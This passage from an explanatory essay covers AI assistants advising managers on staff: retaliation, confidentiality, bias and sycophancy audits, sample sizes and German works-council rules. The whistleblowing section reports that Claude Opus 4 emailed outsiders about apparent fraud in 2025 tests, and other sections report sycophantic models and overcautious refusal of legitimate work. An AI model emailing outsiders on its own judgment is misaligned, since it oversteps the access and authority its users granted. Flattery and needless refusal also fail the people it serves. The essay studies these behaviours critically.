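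The dates also matter legally. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that going ahead with a step the employer was considering before a complaint is not evidence of retaliation. A complaint therefore doesn't protect Priya from ordinary management, and the assistant would be wrong to refuse to discuss her work at all. But if the first record of any problem dates from Wednesday, the assistant should point out that this could look like retaliation and send him to HR.

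### A request to rehearse a hard conversation

Maria's manager wants to practice raising the three errors in the review meeting. This is the easiest of the four requests to support, because practice can help both of them. A weak reply plays an employee who apologizes at once, so the manager learns nothing. It can also go wrong in the other direction by playing the defensive person she has described, which prepares her for a fight. A better reply could set up the exercise like this:

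> I'll play the employee, but I'm making up the reactions, so they aren't a prediction. In the first round, the employee will accept the errors. In the second they'll dispute one, and in the third they'll mention a health problem you didn't ask about. You could open with the errors and ask what happened. After each round, I'll point out anything you assumed without checking.

The third round matters most for Maria. Her manager can practice listening without asking for a diagnosis, offering to involve HR or occupational health, and saying "I don't know yet" when Maria asks about her rating. If the manager has already decided on the rating and wants to practice pretending that the meeting could change it, the assistant should decline that part and help her explain the decision honestly.

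### Confidentiality and the warning about disclosure

The assistant should not share what the manager writes with anyone else on its own initiative. OpenAI tells the model to treat private material from users as confidential unless they authorize sharing it. But other people may be able to read the chat, so a promise like "this stays between us" could be false.

It is harder to say whether the assistant should volunteer a warning that Maria could ask for a copy of a chat about her. OpenAI wants its models to be open about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and many managers would be surprised to learn this. A warning would also help Maria if it led the manager to leave out her diagnosis.

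However, the manager sees the warning only after she has sent the prompt. If it appears in every chat, she will ignore it. The warning could also lead someone with a bad motive to hide that motive better or to delete the conversation, as Krafton's chief executive did.

A short warning answers most of these objections if it comes when names, health details or a possible dispute first appear. The assistant could write, "Other people may be able to read this chat later, including the employee. I don't need her name or medical details." It should never suggest deleting anything, and once a legal claim seems possible, it should tell the manager to keep the chat. The product could do even better by showing a notice before the manager sends the prompt.

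An assistant should be similarly careful with stored memory, because an old complaint about Leo could bias later advice about his promotion. It should avoid saving judgments about other people unless the user asks, and even then it should record them as the user's opinion.

### How professional codes compare

Human advisors on personnel matters face similar demands. The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, asks members in its code to check the accuracy and source of information before anyone uses it in an employment decision. The British equivalent, the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, requires its members to protect personal data, promote fair treatment and challenge conduct they suspect is unlawful or unethical.

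The American Psychological Association has a stricter rule for its members, some of whom advise employers. They may give an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If an examination isn't practical, they must explain how the limited information affects their opinion and restrict their conclusions accordingly. An assistant should follow the same rule when a manager asks whether Leo is a narcissist. It can discuss what he did in three client meetings, but it has no basis for a diagnosis.

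None of these codes forbids comparing employees, so they offer little support for always refusing to rank people. They fit the third position better, since they focus on checking information and being open about its limits.

The comparison with an HR advisor is imperfect. An HR advisor works for the whole employer, which has its own interest in treating Ben lawfully. The advisor can say no to Ben's manager, look up how the company handled similar cases, and talk to Ben. An assistant on the manager's private account has only her as its user and only her version of events. The British institute can also discipline a member who breaks its code, but Ben has no comparable body to complain to about a chatbot's advice. The assistant should therefore be more cautious than a human advisor about judging Ben, and more willing to refer the manager to someone who can speak to him.

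### Whether the assistant should report the manager

If the manager dismisses Priya despite the refusal, the assistant may hold the clearest evidence of his motive. Some people would want it to alert HR or a regulator. A human HR advisor who heard the same admission would be expected to act on it, and Priya may have no other way to find out why she was dismissed.

Developers currently reject unauthorized whistleblowing by their models. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The company itself monitors for policy violations and, after human review, may refer cases to the police, but only if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A retaliatory dismissal would not normally qualify. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise tells Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing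 for now, partly because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgment. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 did sometimes email outsiders about apparent fraud when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly.

The main objection to reporting is that it would often be wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 chats about employees involves a real plan to retaliate, and that a model detects 90% of these plans but also flags 1% of the other chats. Among 100,000 chats, it would correctly report 90 managers and wrongly report 999, so about one report in 12 would be right. These rates are invented, but any rare offense produces the same problem unless false alarms are rarer still. The model also can't distinguish a real plan from a training exercise, or a manager from an HR student. Managers who feared being reported might also stop asking legitimate questions, such as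 how to dismiss someone lawfully.

The objection is weaker when the manager has stated his motive as plainly as Priya's manager did. Even then, the assistant knows only one side of the story, has no reliable way to reach the right person, and could expose Priya's complaint to people who shouldn't know about it. It can still refuse to help, tell him why, and urge him to involve HR. On a business account, the employer can decide whether its staff should review such chats, which leaves the judgment to people who can check the facts. If Priya brings a claim, a court can order the manager to hand over the conversation.

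## Testing an assistant and setting workplace rules for it

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as it intends. The developer or an independent auditor therefore needs to check whether an assistant declines to rate Ben on the basis of three vague remarks and declines to look for grounds against Priya. An employer usually can't change the model, but it can decide whether managers may consult an assistant about their staff, and what they must do before and after.

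### Five tests

| Test | Input | Score | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap identity cues | Notes on Ana and Ben, then the same notes with names and pronouns exchanged | How often the recommendation changes, and in whose favor | The changes favor one group more often than chance would |
| Tell the dispute from each side | Leo's account and his manager's, in separate chats | How often the assistant sides with both | It tells each of them that the other is at fault |
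| Remove the evidence | A request for a rating with full work records, then with only "slow" and "not a team player" | How often it gives a rating in each version | It still gives a rating without the records |
| Push back without new facts | A question about Leo, then several messages such as "I know him, trust me" | How often it abandons a sound answer | It agrees although nothing has changed |
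| Ask for a pretext | Priya's emails, and a manager who wants her gone because she complained | How often it supplies grounds | It lists reasons that would hide his motive |

An assistant that refused every request would pass most of these tests, so the auditor also needs cases where refusing is wrong. In one, the manager recorded Priya's errors months before she complained, and an assistant that won't discuss her work fails. In another, the user pushes back with a genuine new fact. Pulipaka and colleagues included such cases in their sycophancy benchmark, and in all 16 runs the models changed their position when the evidence warranted it.

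In the identity test, the auditor should also reverse the order of the two people, because order mattered more than gender in Rozado's comparisons. The auditor should ask both whether Ben deserves the promotion and whether the company should pass him over, because Guey and colleagues found uneven answers that a single wording would have missed.

An assistant that hears both sides of a dispute can be too harsh on the user, although flattery is the expected failure. In one dilemma, van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the narrator's request for a verdict with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." This was meant to invite agreement, but three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. The score should therefore count unfair blame of the manager as well as of Leo.

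When an assistant lacks the evidence, its final recommendation counts, not the caveats around it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models can recognize that a question lacks information and still give a definite answer. Yuan and colleagues found that 63 of the 72 replies they studied were cautiously worded but still favored one reading.

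Models often answer a question even when they have the option to say they lack the information. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct answer from clinical questions and added an "insufficient information" option, which even the better models chose less than 40% of the time. Asking the assistant how sure it is won't help much either, because a model's stated confidence is unreliable, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). The same paper explains that a model can be right without the evidence because it remembers the answer. Testing the assistant with an invented employee avoids this complication, because the model can't already know facts such as how many of her reports were late.

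The closest precedent for the pretext test is *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), which asked 18 models to pick 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the 200 were unlawful under US federal law, such as "Are you pregnant?", so a random selection would be 25% unlawful on average. When the models knew only the job and its working conditions, none averaged more than 6.6% unlawful questions. The researchers then added a company memo. One version cited an internal policy on what interviewers must assess, and another cited an insurer that wanted nobody with an existing illness.

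With the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unlawful questions rose from zero to 63%, although the researchers had switched off its reasoning. The rate for HR professionals doing the same task rose from 1.2% to 11.6%, and half of the models did worse than the professionals. Newer models often did much better. With the insurance memo, the rate was 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4.

Managers rarely state an unlawful motive as plainly as Priya's manager did. They are more likely to mention a policy or a budget, and the memos suggest that the assistant could give them more help when they do. The auditor should try both kinds of request.

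### Why a test should resemble real use

Klem and Peters compared the apps that managers use with the developers' interface that most studies test. Across four kinds of social sycophancy, such as accepting the user's framing or softening deserved criticism, ChatGPT was sycophantic 82% of the time in the app and 64% through the interface. DeepSeek was sycophantic less often in the app (61%) than through the interface (68%). An auditor who wants to know what managers see has to test the app, and Klem and Peters have released software that automates this.

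Stored memory can make an assistant more agreeable. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models with three memory systems and found that sycophancy was up to 40% higher than when the model could read the earlier conversation itself. The main cause appeared to be that the systems saved snippets of what the user had said and lost the corrections. For example, if Leo's manager complained about him in April and found out in May that Leo had been right, the memory system might keep only the complaint.

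*PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when a user's stored beliefs affect an answer that should be neutral. To apply this to personnel advice, the auditor can run each case twice, once with an empty memory and once with a single old complaint, and compare the ratings.

Test conversations should be long, because nearly all the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came after the first reply. They should include company details, which produced gaps in hiring tests that simple prompts had not. The assistant should have its normal standing instructions, since *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that carefully written instructions can make a model more willing to decline a question it can't answer.

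Auditors often use another model to score replies because there are thousands of long ones to read, but this can introduce new errors. Guey and colleagues found that their scoring had marked some clear disagreement in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral, an error they corrected in nearly 5% of the answers. People should therefore score a sample as well, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

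Existing benchmarks leave out much of what makes a manager's question difficult. Guey and colleagues asked models for one of four fixed answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." When Klem and Peters told a dispute from both sides, they allowed only a one-word verdict. Nghiem and colleagues mainly tested models on choosing questions from a list. Pulipaka and colleagues used longer conversations, but each stayed within a single session. None of these benchmarks requires a model to rank current employees from uneven notes, and none measures what a manager does with the answer.

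### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an assistant recommends a raise for 50% of men and 55% of women with equivalent records. An auditor who wants to detect this gap has to choose how often the test may be wrong. At the usual 5% significance level, a fair assistant fails one time in twenty. With 80% power, the test detects a real gap of the chosen size four times in five. The number of independent answers needed for each group is

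*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the power. The squared term is about 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per group and 3,120 in total. Detecting a gap half as large would require about four times as many answers.

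Matched pairs can reduce this number. An excellent record may earn a raise in both versions and a poor one in neither, so differences between cases no longer obscure the effect of the name. The number of pairs depends on *d*, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ:

*n* = 7.85 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed to detect a gap of 5 points |
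|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,560 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 10% | about 310 |

If the two answers were unrelated, about half the pairs would differ and pairing would save nothing. Models are usually more consistent than that. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in fewer than 6% of pairs.

Sending the same prompt many times is a poor substitute for writing new cases. Klem and Peters sent each of their two-sided disputes to the apps three times, and 91% of the results were the same all three times. If answers to one prompt correlate at 0.8, sending 156 prompts ten times each gives about as much information as 190 independent answers (1,560 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 190).

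The pretext test needs a different calculation because failures may be rare. If an assistant refuses all 100 requests in the test, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because an assistant with that rate would refuse 100 in a row about one time in twenty.

An employer that makes twenty promotion decisions a year, ten about women and ten about men, would need 156 years to collect 3,120 of them. A test of one year's records would detect the five-point gap only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would report a gap that didn't exist. The employer can't use matched pairs of real decisions either, because it doesn't have pairs of employees who differ only in gender. It could instead test its approved assistant on a few hundred matched pairs of invented employees, or ask the provider for the results of such a test.

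### Bans, approved accounts and required procedures

A ban is the simplest rule and is easy to announce. It makes clear that staff records don't belong in a chatbot, but managers can still use one on their own phones. The clearest evidence on what people do under a ban comes from the peer review experiment at ICML, where more than a fifth of the reviewers who were barred from using a model said they had used one anyway. Most of the data breaches that Denmark's regulator described also happened in organizations with rules against such use.

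That evidence doesn't prove bans are useless. Breach reports cover only cases in which a rule failed, and the experiment doesn't show how many more reviewers would have used a model without the ban. Employment Law Worldview, a law-firm blog, asserts that staff use these tools whether employers permit, tolerate or prohibit them, but gives no figures. Even if a ban reduces use, a manager who breaks it has a reason to hide the chat from HR, the people most likely to notice bad advice.

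When managers use an assistant through an approved business account, the employer knows about it, has a contract for it, and can limit what they use it for. These limits can be specific. For example, Netzwerk Q's *Richtlinie zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen in der Ausbildung* (2026), a template for German companies that train apprentices, treats free ChatGPT on a private account separately from Copilot on a company account, has the company check which functions and purposes it has approved, and includes a register of AI systems.

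An employer could let managers use an assistant for help with wording and rehearsal in personnel decisions, but not for ratings, rankings or choosing whom to dismiss. But a manager can cross this limit without noticing. For example, if she asks for a "firmer" version of a review, the assistant may describe one late report as a habit.

A required procedure regulates the decision itself, so it protects the employee even when the manager has secretly consulted ChatGPT at home. For example, every low rating might need dated evidence and a conversation with the employee. This approach takes the most time, so an employer should reserve it for decisions that affect someone's pay or job. Combining it with an approved account seems better than a ban, because managers then have a permitted way to get help and the employee has some protection if a manager uses a different account.

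Employers usually pair rules like these with training. Evidence that a general course on AI changes managers' decisions is hard to find, but a reminder at the moment of decision looks promising. When HR professionals in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues saw the policy memo with a detailed reminder of the law, 1.9% of the questions they chose were unlawful, compared with 11.6% without the reminder. Each group had only 36 people, and they were choosing interview questions, not rating anyone. Still, adding a few lines about the law to the appraisal form would take little work.

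### The Hamburg ruling on private ChatGPT accounts

In Germany, the type of account also affects what an employer has to negotiate with its works council. The council has a right of *co-determination* on some matters, which means the employer needs its agreement, while on others the employer only has to inform or consult it.

On January 16, 2024, Hamburg's labor court ruled on an employer that had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and published guidelines for it. Employees had to open private accounts at their own expense and use them through a web browser. The group works council asked for an interim injunction that would make the employer block ChatGPT. According to Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, an article for the law firm Littler, the court refused for these reasons:

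- The guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which is not subject to co-determination, rather than their conduct at the workplace.
- The employer could not monitor private accounts. It could see browser records, but it already had an agreement with the council about browsers.
- The council had not shown a concrete risk to health.

The court added that the employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI. But a breach of that duty would not entitle the council to an injunction.

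The ruling came from a lower court in interim proceedings, and it depended heavily on the private accounts. The law firm Loschelder (2024) warned employers not to read it as permission to introduce any AI without the council. A company account can create the monitoring that the court found missing. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* explains that if Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, anyone who reads them can see who said what.

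Later guidance gives works councils a larger role. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an employers' association, says that introducing AI at work regularly requires the council's agreement. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists clear rules on how staff use AI among the matters that need agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg court's view of the guidelines. Covington also lists principles for assessing employees, so a German employer should negotiate an AI-supported appraisal procedure with its council before using it. The governing coalition's planned reforms could change some of these rights.

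The Hamburg reasoning gives employers an incentive to rely on private accounts, because they then have less to negotiate with the works council. But with private accounts, the employer has no data protection contract and no access to the chats. An employer that wants to protect its staff's data should provide the accounts and accept the negotiation.

### One appraisal, step by step

Maria's manager still has to settle her annual rating by Friday. A required procedure could take her through these steps:

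1. **Write down the evidence and a provisional rating.** Before opening the assistant, she notes that Maria's work was accurate for the 31 weeks before her leave, and that she made errors on November 12, November 20 and December 1. She writes "below expectations." The dates make it harder for three recent errors to stand for the whole year, and the provisional rating preserves her own opinion before the assistant can influence it.
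2. **Consult the assistant without identifying details.** She leaves out Maria's name, illness and union role. This protects Maria's privacy and removes some cues that could bias the answer.
3. **Ask for the case against the rating.** She doesn't ask the assistant for a rating of its own. A German lawyer, Löffler (2026), in *Rechtlich relevante Aspekte beim Einsatz von KI*, warns that the more concrete an AI system's proposal is, the more it influences the person who decides. The assistant replies that most of the year went well, and asks how many errors colleagues made and whether the work had changed. The manager finds that her other analysts averaged two errors in the same five weeks, and that the payroll software changed in September, while Maria was away.
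4. **Hear the employee.** Maria says that two of her errors came from a new form that nobody had shown her. The manager checks the files and finds that she is right. No assistant could have supplied this, because it wasn't in the notes.
5. **Decide.** The manager changes the rating to "meets expectations," arranges training on the form, and gives her reasons in her own words. If she can't explain the rating without the assistant's text, she isn't ready to give it.
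6. **Record the use.** She saves the chat and notes what she asked and what changed. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) recommends keeping links or logs when an employer expects disclosure. Maria or HR can then find out what part the assistant played.

Experiments support some of these steps better than others, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. The times in the table are rough estimates.

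| Step | Experimental support | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dated evidence | Yes, from managers who kept diaries of their employees' work | 30 |
| Provisional rating first | Mixed | 5 |
| No identifying details | Yes for bias, from tests of models rather than managers | 5 |
| Case against the rating | Indirect, from research without AI | 10 |
| Hearing the employee | Indirect, from experiments on asking for someone's perspective | 30 |
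| Deciding in her own words | None found | 5 |
| Recording the use | None found | 5 |

The evidence on deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion, including one in which they decided first. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their later answers still moved toward the AI's bias.

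Older research also supports asking for the opposing case. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judged evidence with less bias when told to consider the opposite, and that this worked better than telling them to be fair. However, an assistant can argue against a correct rating as fluently as against a wrong one. If the manager had started with a deserved "meets expectations," the same request would have produced a case for marking Maria down. The manager should therefore change the rating only because of a fact she has checked, not because the argument sounds good.

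The steps take about 90 minutes per employee, or 12 hours for a team of eight. An hour of each appraisal goes to collecting evidence and talking to the employee, which a fair appraisal requires with or without an assistant. A manager who has skipped both until now will find all 90 minutes a new burden, and may go back to her private account.

She can also complete the form without following the procedure. She might ask the assistant for a rating and enter it as her own provisional one, or make up her mind before the meeting with Maria. Löffler explains that approving an AI system's proposal without examining it does not count as human review under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, and a signed form wouldn't change that.

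HR could check one appraisal in ten by asking the manager to explain the rating using only the work records. It could also count how often ratings change after the employee speaks at the appraisal meeting. If none of 200 ratings changed, the meetings have probably become a formality. HR should not turn that count into a target, though, because managers could meet it by entering provisional ratings they already plan to change.
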